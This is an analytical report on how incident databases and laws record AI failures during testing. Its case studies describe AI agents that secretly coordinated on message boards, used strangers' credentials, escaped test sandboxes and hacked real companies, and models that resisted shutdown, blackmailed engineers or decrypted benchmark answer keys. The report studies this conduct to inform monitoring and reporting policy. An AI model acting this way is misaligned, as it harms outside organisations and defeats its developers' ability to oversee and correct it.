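Neither the OECD's definition nor the AIID's rules exclude developers as harmed parties. Atherton and McGregor define a harmed party as a person, group, institution, property interest or social system that suffered the consequence, which could include the developer. SB 53's deception clause goes further, because it applies only when the model deceives the developer.

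There are good reasons to count a developer's losses. If an AI agent wiped a hospital's records, nobody would dismiss the event because the hospital had chosen to use the agent. A developer that uses its own agents for everyday work is in much the same position, and its employees can lose work or have private data exposed without having agreed to the risk.

The argument against counting a caught failure as a near miss is that a developer running a test has already accepted some losses, such as the cost of repeating a training run. This argument covers losses the test was meant to risk, but it is weaker when an agent damages something outside the test.

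The edge of the test environment is therefore a better dividing line than the edge of the company. The definitions could include "harm to the developer or its staff outside the environment in which the developer intended the system to act". A wasted training run or a ruined disposable machine would not count, while an outage of systems that other staff rely on would. The GitHub post was made outside the intended environment, but someone would still have to show that losing control of the result was a harm. If record-keepers prefer to protect only outsiders, "harm to a third party" would also be clear, but it would leave out employees.

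When OpenAI decides which cases to publish, its investigators ask whether anyone outside the company was affected, according to Gulf News. But the company has also published cases that affected nobody outside. One reason it gives, quoted in Financial Express, is that such cases may "reveal weaknesses in safeguards".

### Is a network filter part of the system?

Under the AIID's rule, the blocked attack is a near harm only if the filter is independent of the AI system. Atherton and McGregor define a system broadly, so a filter that the developer installed to contain its agent probably counts as part of the system, and an attack it blocks would not be a near harm.

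If the target company's own firewall had blocked the same attack, the event could instead be a near harm, because that firewall is separate from the AI system and so counts as an outside factor. Although the agent did the same thing in both cases, an attack that reaches the target's firewall is more serious because it has already passed every safeguard the developer had.

Engineers use "independent" in another sense, in which two barriers are independent if the failure of one does not make the failure of the other more likely. The two layers that OpenAI added in September are meant to be independent in this sense, although the same company runs both. A filter can also be independent of a model in this sense, because the model cannot change the filter's settings, and still be part of the system as the AIID defines it.

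It is harder to decide whether the people who watch the agents count as part of the system. The staff who stopped the September run were supervising the agent, whereas the worker who cut the robot's power happened to be nearby. Counting supervisors as part of the system would let a developer keep near harms off the record by hiring more supervisors, but excluding them would make every routine shutdown by an alert employee a possible near miss.

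Adding one sentence to the AIID's guide would settle both points: "A safeguard is built in if the developer or deployer installed it, or employs the person who operates it, to contain this system." That wording would keep most blocked attacks out of the incident collection. A second sentence could let the most informative ones back in: "An event may still be a near harm if it defeated at least one such safeguard and put an identifiable party in credible danger." An agent that escaped its sandbox and reached a company's login page before the developer's monitor cut it off would qualify. An attack that the first filter blocked would not, and neither would the September event, which put nobody in credible danger.

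The OECD could clarify its position by adding "whether or not a safeguard prevented the harm" to its note on near misses. It would then need a way to separate the thousands of events a firewall blocks each day from the few that get through several layers of safeguards. A field recording what prevented the harm, with options for luck, an outsider, the developer's last safeguard and an earlier safeguard, would do this without a new category.

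SB 53's deception clause is similarly ambiguous. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but it is unclear whether an attempt counts if the monitoring catches it. If caught attempts do not count, the clause applies mainly to deception that succeeded at first and that the developer discovered later. Adding "or attempts to subvert" would cover the deceptions that developers are most likely to know about.

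## How incident monitors have labelled failures during testing

The OECD's monitor and the AIID both hold records of models misbehaving in tests, but the labels do not always follow the organisations' own rules. The AIID has editors write its records, while the OECD uses language models. Every OECD entry carries a warning not to report it as the official view of the OECD or its member countries.

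### How the OECD's monitor produces a label

The monitor's material comes from Event Registry, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same happening into an "event". The OECD describes five steps:

1. The monitor collects events that Event Registry has tagged with AI-related concepts, such as generative AI or facial recognition.
2. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, reads a summary of each event and filters out those that seem irrelevant. The larger GPT-4o then sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
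3. The same models classify each article separately from its text, and the event takes the most common label among its articles. If GPT-4o called an event an incident but two of its three articles come out as hazards, the event becomes a hazard.
4. OpenAI's o3-mini writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the type of harm, using three articles from different outlets.
5. The monitor finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether any of them belongs with the new event. If none does, the monitor creates a new entry.

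For the fifth step, software turns each summary into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two summaries with vectors *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Summaries with nearly the same meaning should score close to 1. The score only produces the shortlist, and o3-mini makes the decision.

The process runs daily on events one to four days old, and the monitor adds articles to an entry for up to four days after the event. The OECD warns that later articles "are likely to be misclassified as a separate event".

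The OECD's description of its current method puts the number of new entries at around 10 a day in a table, and at 30 a day on average in a note below the table. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* contained about 17,629 entries in mid-September 2026, including some from before the current method began in November 2024. At 30 a day, the current method alone would have produced more than 20,000 by then, so 30 cannot be the average for the whole period unless the OECD has deleted many entries. It could be a more recent rate.

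The vote among articles should reduce errors when many outlets cover an event. If each article has an 80% chance of getting the right label, a majority vote of three would be wrong about 10% of the time, compared with 20% for a single article. The real benefit is probably smaller, because outlets often reprint the same agency story and the models may make the same mistake each time. The vote doesn't help with a test result that only one outlet reports.

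### Experiments labelled as hazards

Developers and researchers have published many experiments in which models deceive people or disobey instructions. The monitor has entries for four of the best known and labels all of them as hazards.

- In May 2025, the OECD's *AI Models Defy Shutdown* covered experiments in which models including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got round shutdown commands or threatened engineers with blackmail.
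- In September 2025, the OECD's *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* covered tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Models hid their goals and adapted to avoid detection.
- In March 2026, the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* described a model that worked out which benchmark it was taking, BrowseComp, and decrypted the answers.
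- In April 2026, the OECD's *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* covered a study of emotion-like states inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, which led to blackmail and cheating in high-pressure simulations.

The published reasons are nearly identical. Nobody had suffered harm, but the same behaviour could plausibly cause harm in another setting. In the answer-key case, the reason was that AI systems "might circumvent controls or restrictions in real-world scenarios". The labels are therefore based on how the models tend to behave. A model that defeats a benchmark's encryption may defeat other controls too, so the argument for plausible harm in the answer-key case does not depend on the less direct effects of a misleading score.

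These entries support the view that the hazard category already covers failures in testing. All four failures were contained, and the monitor recorded them without any change to the definition.

The label "hazard" does little to distinguish failures during testing from other hazards. Of the 17 entries at the top of the OECD monitor's list in mid-September 2026, eight were hazards. Six of these recorded warnings, proposals or promises by officials, lawmakers and executives, such as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saying in a television interview that swarms of agents might take over the internet. The other two covered a study of overreliance on chatbots and worries about a new Meta product. None of the eight reported a particular model failing a particular test. The OECD's *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* is also labelled a hazard, but it rests on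 assessments of what the model could do rather than on actual misbehaviour.

The models sometimes label individual articles inconsistently. Of the first 28 articles attached to the entry on OpenAI and Apollo's tests, they classified 23 as hazards, one as an incident and four as "complementary information", a category missing from the OECD's description of its method. TechCrunch, Yahoo! Finance and RocketNews ran a story under the same headline. The models labelled the story a hazard at TechCrunch and complementary information at the other two. The explanation for the one incident label was that the tests had already demonstrated the harms. That label may have been a mistake, and the vote overrode it.

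The monitor accepted the same argument in another case. In September 2026, researchers showed that AI assistants could exploit a flaw in Georgia's voting equipment to match voters to their ballots. The monitor labelled this an incident because the researchers had demonstrated the vulnerability, although its summary doesn't mention any voter's ballot being exposed outside the research. If a demonstration is enough, the shutdown and blackmail experiments should arguably be incidents too.

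### Twelve entries for one attack

At least 12 entries in the monitor, dated 20 July to 6 September 2026, mention the attack on Hugging Face. Ten have the label "incident" and two have the label "hazard". The earliest, the OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), came before OpenAI's statement that its models were responsible.

The four-day window explains some of the repetition. Journalists covered the story for weeks, usually with something new to report. On 6 August, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026) added that the agents had communicated secretly for months. On 19 August, the OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026) covered the company's pause in development. On 23 August, the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting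 US Investigation* (2026) reported an investigation by the state of Alabama and combined the Hugging Face attack with cases at Anthropic and Meta. On 6 September, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) mostly covered a different event and mentioned Hugging Face in one sentence.

But the window cannot explain entries made only a day apart. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* is dated 25 July, and its *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) is dated 26 July. Two more appeared on 28 July, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* and *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer*. The grouping step compares each new event with those already in the monitor, so it should have merged these entries and many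 of the August ones. Perhaps o3-mini treated stories that named additional victims as new events.

The monitor's design probably adds to the problem. It writes an entry's summary when it creates the entry and does not update it, so facts that come out a week later may make the next story look less like the original summary.

The two hazard labels are harder to defend. On 31 July, the OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) justified its label on the grounds that no harm had yet occurred, although its summary reported breaches at Hugging Face and Modal. The OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026) is labelled a hazard despite its title. It drew on press coverage of an experimental feature that lets OpenAI's coding agent work unsupervised for days, and the models classified the feature instead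 of the attack. Different models produce the labels and the summaries, sometimes from different articles, and the process does not ensure that the two agree.

All the models in the process come from OpenAI, so they are labelling news about their own developer's failures. There is no clear sign that this biased the labels in OpenAI's favour. The models labelled the attack an incident in ten of the 12 entries, and their two mistakes look more like confusion than leniency.

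### Was it critical infrastructure?

The published reason for a label is sometimes inadequate even when the label is right. The OECD's 21 July entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, classified the attack as an incident because it "qualifies as disruption of critical infrastructure". Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The published reason doesn't identify any essential service that stopped or explain why the platform is critical infrastructure, though one could argue that it has become critical because so many companies build on it.

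Other entries use "critical infrastructure" inconsistently. In February 2026, the OECD's *AI-Generated Code Causes Production Failure and Employee Firing at Indian Startup* (2026) treated the start-up's own production system as critical infrastructure. In September, an entry called the German programming wiki that OpenAI's agents took over "a critical online infrastructure". Six days after the Hugging Face entry, the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Experiences Brief Service Outage* (2026) described Claude as a "commercial AI service platform rather than critical infrastructure", but still argued for the label "incident". It is hard to think of a definition that would include the start-up's system and the wiki but exclude Claude.

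The attack on Hugging Face was still an incident because it harmed property, the reason several other entries give. The first entry reports that the agent reached internal data and service credentials. Because of the mistake, a count of attacks on critical infrastructure would include a coding wiki.

### Anthropic's search through 141,006 test runs

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar, and on 30 July it published the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. The earliest case dated from April.

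The tests required the models to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told them that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. The machines were in fact online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment.

Claude Opus 4.7 was responsible for four of the six runs, all against the same organisation, whose website had the same name as the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In each run it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on.

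Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed online for about an hour. The package ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Claude used credentials from that machine to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, the model reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it convinced itself that it was still in a simulation.

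In the remaining run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day the review began and contacted the three organisations on 27 July. It had reached two of them by the time it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The six runs were among 141,006, so if Anthropic had checked a random sample of 1,000 instead, it would have had only about a 4% chance of finding any of them.

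Anthropic described the cases as closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had good reason to think they were in a simulation, and the newest one stopped on its own. But Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real, and Anthropic conceded that Mythos 5 had gone to lengths that "fall short of ideal behavior". The company also asked METR to review the transcripts independently. The OECD's definition covers both use and malfunction, so how the cases are labelled depends little on which kind of failure they were.

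The OECD's monitor recorded all three breaches in a single entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests*, and labelled it an incident. The entry bases the label on harm to property, which fits, and on the category for violations of rights, which it does not explain. On 1 September, after Anthropic had published its changes to its safeguards, the monitor added another entry for the same breaches, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), and labelled it an incident too.

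Editors at the AI Incident Database gave each organisation's breach its own number, from 1627 to 1629. Opus 4.7's four runs share number 1627 because they hit the same organisation. News stories usually covered all three breaches, so the same article appears under each number, as with the WIRED story in the database's *Report 7690*.

Counting entries gives opposite impressions of OpenAI and Anthropic, depending on the monitor. The OECD's monitor has at least 12 entries mentioning OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and two devoted to Anthropic's breaches, while the AIID has one record for the attack and three for the breaches.

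### The UK institute's tests

In early August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed similar behaviour in its own tests. It had set models 122 cybersecurity challenges, and in 10 of them agents took "autonomous, unsanctioned action on the live internet", according to Live in the Future (2026), a weekly summary of AI news. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for most of the 10, and an OpenAI model was also involved. That is about 8% of the challenges, far above the rate in Anthropic's review, but Anthropic counted break-ins at real organisations, whereas the institute counted any unsanctioned action online.

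The OECD's monitor filed the tests together with a separate case at Meta under the title *AI Models Exploit Security Vulnerabilities During Testing, Raising Safety Concerns*. According to its summary and published reason, agents created fake identities to deceive real software developers and tried to insert malicious code into real open-source projects. The monitor applied the label "incident" because the agents had made direct attempts and put pressure on the projects' maintainers, "despite no successful harm".

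Labelling a harmless attempt an incident contradicts the OECD's definition, under which it is at most a hazard. One could argue that volunteers or staff lost time or suffered distress dealing with the fake developers, but then the monitor's stated reason should have identified that as the harm. Meta's case might justify the label by itself, since Live in the Future reports that a Meta model exploited a third party's vulnerability after a misconfiguration gave it internet access. Because the monitor combined the two cases, readers can't tell which one the label describes.

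The AIID gave the institute's tests their own record, number 1633. Its rules allow this more easily because a near harm is enough and the agents targeted real projects.

### Numbered records in the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* (2026), which covers the Hugging Face attack, lists both OpenAI and Hugging Face as harmed parties. An editor has therefore treated OpenAI, the developer, as a victim of its own model.

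The record also shows an advantage of human editing. It collects 12 reports about the attack under one number, and the editor's notes include findings that researchers published on 25 September, more than two months after the event. The OECD's monitor created another entry in response to new information, while the AIID's editor added it to the existing one.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1629* (2026), on the research model that scanned 9,000 targets, lists Irregular as a deployer alongside Anthropic. It lists the harmed party as an unidentified company, since Anthropic did not name the victims. In September, the editors linked the record to a fourth case from Anthropic's evaluations, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly gained administrator access to a third party's system.

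In all of these records, the model reached something outside the test. One of them, number 1613, dated 7 April 2026 on the AI Incident Database's *Anthropic* page, comes closer to a contained failure. Anthropic had told an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to get out of a secured sandbox and contact a researcher. It did so, and later posted details of its escape on several publicly reachable websites. Anthropic reported that the model had not reached its own parameters or the company's internal systems.

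The page lists Anthropic among the harmed parties. The escape was part of the assignment, so the harm presumably lies in the public posts, which could have helped someone else break out of a similar sandbox. The case resembles the one in which an OpenAI model posted an unpublished result to GitHub. If the AIID's editors treated that post the same way, it would have an incident number too, with OpenAI as the harmed party. Neither case was fully contained, because outsiders could read what the models had posted.

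A test can also produce an incident when people direct the agents. In October 2026, the security firm Cathedral used AI agents to get into some of Anthropic's business systems during testing that Anthropic had invited. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had gained limited access and said it had not fully followed the rules of the test. The AIID recorded this as incident 1789, based on a single report.

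### Disclosure, coverage and harm

Anthropic's breaches did real harm, but for up to three months they could not appear in any public record because neither Anthropic nor the two victims it later made contact with had noticed them. OpenAI's disclosure of an attack of its own led Anthropic to search its logs and publish what it found. Victims can also disclose attacks, and Hugging Face announced the OpenAI attack on 16 July, five days before OpenAI did, but a contained failure has no victim to announce it.

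Press coverage matters more to the OECD than to the AIID because the OECD's monitor works only from news stories. The OECD describes the tool on its list page as an "automated media discourse monitor". Its trend analysis tracks shares of media coverage, which depend on journalists' interest as well as the number of failures. The AIID's editors also accept a developer's own account as a report. For example, Anthropic's post is one of the 16 reports attached to record 1629.

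Once a failure is public, harm mostly affects which label it gets. At the AIID, harm also affects whether a test failure gets an incident number at all. The OECD's labels are less dependable, as its label on the UK tests and its two hazard labels on the Hugging Face attack show.

Incident dates also depend on what developers disclose. Anthropic did not specify when each breach happened, so the AIID's editors dated all three to the day Anthropic announced them. A chart of these records by month would put all three breaches in July, although the earliest took place in April.

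## Whether recording harmless failures prevents harmful ones

The value of a wider category for AI failures depends on whether the records help prevent harm. For that to happen, someone has to notice the failure, record it, report it to a person with the power to act, and choose a remedy that works. Aviation and nuclear power have decades of experience with this process. OpenAI's accounts of the weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face show how it went in one AI case.

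### Near misses in aviation and nuclear power

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

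The crash helped persuade the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to create the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff send it accounts of mistakes and close calls. NASA runs the system so that the reports do not go straight to the FAA. Its analysts remove identifying details, look for hazards and alert people who can fix them. The FAA normally waives the penalty for someone who broke a rule unintentionally and reported it within ten days, unless the event was an accident or a crime.

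*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* identifies a conflict between learning and accountability in several industries. People will not volunteer reports to an agency that might fine them, so a single reporting system rarely serves both purposes. The FAA has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of aviation staff.

One study cited in the same paper estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added details to another 7%. In an emergency department, healthcare workers identified most of the new incidents, but patients, families and hospital risk managers found others. These figures do not measure how many accidents the reports prevented, and a bird strike is much easier to recognise than a deceptive AI agent.

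The effect on accidents is harder to establish. Fatal crashes of American airliners are far rarer than in the 1970s, and supporters of confidential reporting often give it part of the credit. But airlines also adopted ground-proximity warnings, collision-avoidance systems and better simulators over the same decades, so the overall trend cannot show how much the reports contributed. The stronger evidence comes from cases where someone reported a particular hazard, such as a confusing chart, and someone else corrected it.

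In one case from nuclear power, people recorded a warning but did not act on it in time. In September 1977, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio stuck open and let cooling water escape. Misleading instruments led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling, but they found the open valve in time and the reactor was not damaged. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's designer, wrote memos urging the company to give operators clearer instructions. Eighteen months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, another Babcock & Wilcox plant. The new instructions had not reached the operators, who also cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

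The case is persuasive because the two events were so alike. But historians study Davis-Besse because of the accident at Three Mile Island. They have much less reason to study the many ignored reports that were not followed by an accident, so cases like this cannot show how often a near miss predicts a disaster.

### Heinrich's ratio

In 1931, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed that for every accident causing a major injury, there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Safety managers often draw this ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top. If the ratio were fixed, a company that halved its harmless accidents would also halve its serious ones, and collecting reports of harmless events would be a reliable way to save lives.

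Critics have two main objections. Nobody can check Heinrich's figures because his original records have not survived, and later studies found different ratios. More importantly, even a stable ratio would not show that minor and serious accidents have the same causes. A refinery can reduce trips and falls without making an explosion less likely. After an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an independent panel found that BP had treated its low rate of personal injuries as a sign that its industrial processes were safe.

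Harmless AI failures are useful warnings when they share a mechanism with harmful ones. Inventing a citation in a test has little in common with breaking into a server, so a combined count of the two would predict neither. Cheating in tests is more closely related to the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the attack grew out of the agents' attempts to fool a test's automatic scorer.

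### OpenAI's agents from May to July 2026

The May events happened in training runs, and the later ones in cybersecurity tests. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they began leaving notes for one another in an internal package store, a service that supplies them with software, and the notes grew into a shared message board. The table follows OpenAI's technical report and lists what the company's staff knew at each point.

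| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One agent left a note asking others for a missing file. | No sign that anyone noticed |
| 13 May | Others found the notes and began replying. One used a stranger's Hugging Face credential to look for the file. | No sign that anyone noticed |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission and created files on Hugging Face with strangers' credentials. | Around this date, an internal team saw an agent using the board and some of the forbidden internet access. |
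| 26–27 June | Agents in a cybersecurity test gained administrator control of the package store and scanned the internal network. | An alert led staff to the test and the message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. |
| 4–5 July | Heavy activity by the agents put the package store out of service. | Staff opened a security incident, found the administrator-level compromise and rebuilt the store. |
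| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumed the tests. Agents regained internet access and started a new board. | No sign that anyone noticed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face. | Staff did not know that their own agents were responsible. |
| 19–20 July | Agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. | An alert prompted an investigation, and staff connected the agents to the attack. |

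At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, such as access credentials (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*).

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the attack. They found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part.

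METR's work supports OpenAI's account of the attack's scale but not its account of what staff knew beforehand. OpenAI limited the review to 26 June through 13 July, and nearly all the records the researchers read dated from 7 July or later. The review did not cover OpenAI's own response. The right-hand column of the table therefore depends on OpenAI's own account, except for Hugging Face's part. The researchers also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the records.

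The test's design helped to cause the trouble. It had 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other:

(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

In May, agents had also begun probing their surroundings when they could not complete a task. On 8 May, an agent needed files from the internet, which it could not reach, for a task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible. The agent tried to get round the restriction and failed. Recording these failures and their circumstances might have revealed the link between probing and impossible tasks before July.

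### What each approach would have recorded

The notes and the forbidden internet access fit the OECD's definition of a hazard, since agents that cooperate in secret and reach the internet could plausibly cause harm. The outage was also at least a hazard. But the OECD's monitor relies on news stories, and OpenAI did not publish its first account until 21 July, so the monitor could not have recorded the earlier events while they might still have served as warnings.

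Under the AI Incident Database's rules, editors would probably have left out the notes and the network scan, both of which stayed inside the company. The use of strangers' credentials in May is more likely to count as an incident or near harm, because it involved identifiable people outside OpenAI. The outage is a doubtful case. The editors could have filed any of these events as an issue, but only if someone had made it public.

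California's SB 53 would probably not have required a report in May or June either, since OpenAI does not describe the agents as deceiving its staff at that stage. A duty to report particular acts, such as unauthorised communication between agents, could have applied. Under such a duty, with California's 15-day deadline, OpenAI would have had to report the late-May events by about 10 June, a month before the attack. It would have had until 12 July, the second day of the intrusion, to report the June alert, and until 20 July to report the compromise found on 5 July. A wider duty would have needed a much shorter deadline for anyone outside OpenAI to receive the June and July warnings in time.

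A reporting deadline would not have helped with events that nobody noticed. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence that the agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts by 13 May and sent the site unusual files. Other researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were probing for a way in, but saw no sign of a breach at that stage. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event, but the researchers said the activity went further than OpenAI's August report described. Two people familiar with a separate case involving the RubyGems software repository told Reuters that OpenAI's staff learned of its agents' role only after an outside group found it.

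### Could a report have prevented the attack?

The strongest reason to doubt that a report would have helped is that OpenAI already had much of the information it would have contained. On 27 June, responders knew that agents in the test were using a message board and moving through the network, but on-call staff let the test continue. Staff responded more seriously on 5 July, when they took the store offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and told the software's maker about the flaw. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet about a day later. An official who received the same facts might have been satisfied with the repair.

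The team that saw the message board in late May was not leading the response in July, and OpenAI wrote that the importance of the agents' communication was "not apparent" to the leaders of that response. A record open to both groups could have shown the July responders that agents had been leaving notes since training runs eight weeks earlier. They might then have asked why the agents kept seeking one another out, instead of concentrating on the compromised store. An internal record would have been enough for that, without a public database or a law.

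An early response could also have changed the model that led the attack, an unreleased research system that was in training while the first message board existed. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind it and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply during the run. Some agents had earned rewards for getting answers in unintended ways. A pause in late May might therefore have interrupted this behaviour as well as cutting off access. OpenAI has not tested this by training a similar model without the board, so the effect is plausible but unmeasured.

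OpenAI's technical report concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post OpenAI published the same day, makes the slightly firmer claim that they "should" have. The post also claims that the company's current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This result is retrospective, and OpenAI had used hindsight to improve the monitors' ability to catch this kind of behaviour. It is still informative, because the monitors did not run on these tests at all.

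The company's priorities also affected whether an alert would have stopped the tests. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report, describes emails that two employees sent to senior executives months before the attack, saying they worried that staff were not monitoring new models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so that the models could be released on time. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. If the employees' account is right, the executives who received the warnings were also trying to meet a release schedule. A regulator would not have had that conflict, which is the best argument for sending some reports outside the company.

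A public warning in early June might have helped other developers more than OpenAI. OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to search its own test logs, and the earlier warning might have prompted that search weeks sooner. That would have been too late to prevent Anthropic's April breach, but perhaps not the other two.

If a late-May report had led OpenAI to stop the affected runs until it understood the message board, the report would probably have prevented the July attack in the form it took. Filing a report and continuing the runs would probably have changed little, and the June alert shows that this was a real possibility.

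### The cost of volume

The precursors look important now because the attack followed them. In May, a note asking for a missing file was one oddity in a very large number of runs, and a rule broad enough to catch it would also have caught many other things.

Suppose, for illustration, that a rule had made 1% of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched in July reportable. That review alone would have produced about 1,410 reports, nearly as many as the 1,604 entries the AI Incident Database had numbered by the time it added the attack on Hugging Face. Reading the reports at ten minutes each would take 235 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work. Anthropic actually found six break-ins, or about one in every 23,500 runs.

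Staff who file hundreds of trivial reports may also start to treat all reports as routine, including those that matter. Something similar may have happened on 27 June, because an alert about hacking can look like normal activity during a hacking test. This is only a guess, since OpenAI has not explained why the on-call staff let the test continue.

Grouping similar runs, as the AI Incident Database does with its variants, can remove much of the workload. If 1,300 of the 1,410 reports were about agents that looked for an answer key after failing a task, one entry could cover all 1,300, as long as someone checked the group for anything worse.

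### Severity thresholds and aggregate rates

A threshold would require individual reports only for more serious events. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a numerical one. Its analysts estimate the chance that a significant reactor event would have led to core damage, and they class the event as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million. They can do this because engineers have detailed models of how a reactor's safety systems fail, but nobody has a comparable model of how an AI agent's note might lead to a break-in.

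AI developers can instead base thresholds on the boundaries an agent crosses. A rule covering only agents that reached outsiders' systems would have included the use of strangers' credentials in May but not the message board or the June network scan. If the rule covered any unauthorised communication between agents, it would have included the first note on 12 May, along with many harmless ones. OpenAI is developing broader triggers like this for its internal response, including attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents.

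Such triggers rely less on staff discretion, which failed in June. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. The responders on 27 June had confirmed that the activity was real, so this rule would have led to a pause if OpenAI had ranked a network scan by an agent in a hacking test among the most severe alerts.

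For less serious failures, developers could publish rates instead of individual reports. A rate needs a denominator, such as the number of runs, and should be broken down by severity. In the training run that OpenAI reviewed, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat while its most serious forms became much more common, an increase that a single combined rate would have hidden.

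Recorded failure rates also depend on how well the developer looks for failures. The developer can correct for this by planting known examples of misbehaviour in the logs and measuring the share that the monitors catch. Dividing the number of real events detected by that share gives an estimate of the true number. The invented figures below are for two years with 100,000 runs each.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
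|---|---|---|
| Real events detected | 300 | 360 |
| Planted examples caught | 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Estimated real events | 300 ÷ 0.6 = 500 | 360 ÷ 0.9 = 400 |

The company detected more events in the second year, although its models probably misbehaved less. The estimate relies on planted examples, so the true number is higher if real agents' misconduct is better hidden than those examples.

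### Evidence that would settle the question

The most direct test would compare harmless failures with later harmful ones across developers. Each developer would log failures in training and testing in a common format, recording the type of act, its severity, the model, the number of runs and the share of runs that were monitored. Researchers could then check whether the kinds of failure that became more common later caused harm, and whether developers that acted on their logs had fewer harmful events than those that only kept them. They would also need records of the failures that no harm followed, which histories of famous accidents usually omit.

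This comparison would take years, because serious events are rare and there are few frontier developers. Suppose the industry averages four serious incidents a year and they occur independently. Even if no company changed anything, about 24% of years would have two or fewer by chance. One quiet year after a new reporting law would therefore be weak evidence that the law worked. Companies may also change their monitoring, models and security at the same time as their reporting, which would make the effect of reporting hard to isolate, as it is in the long-term aviation figures.

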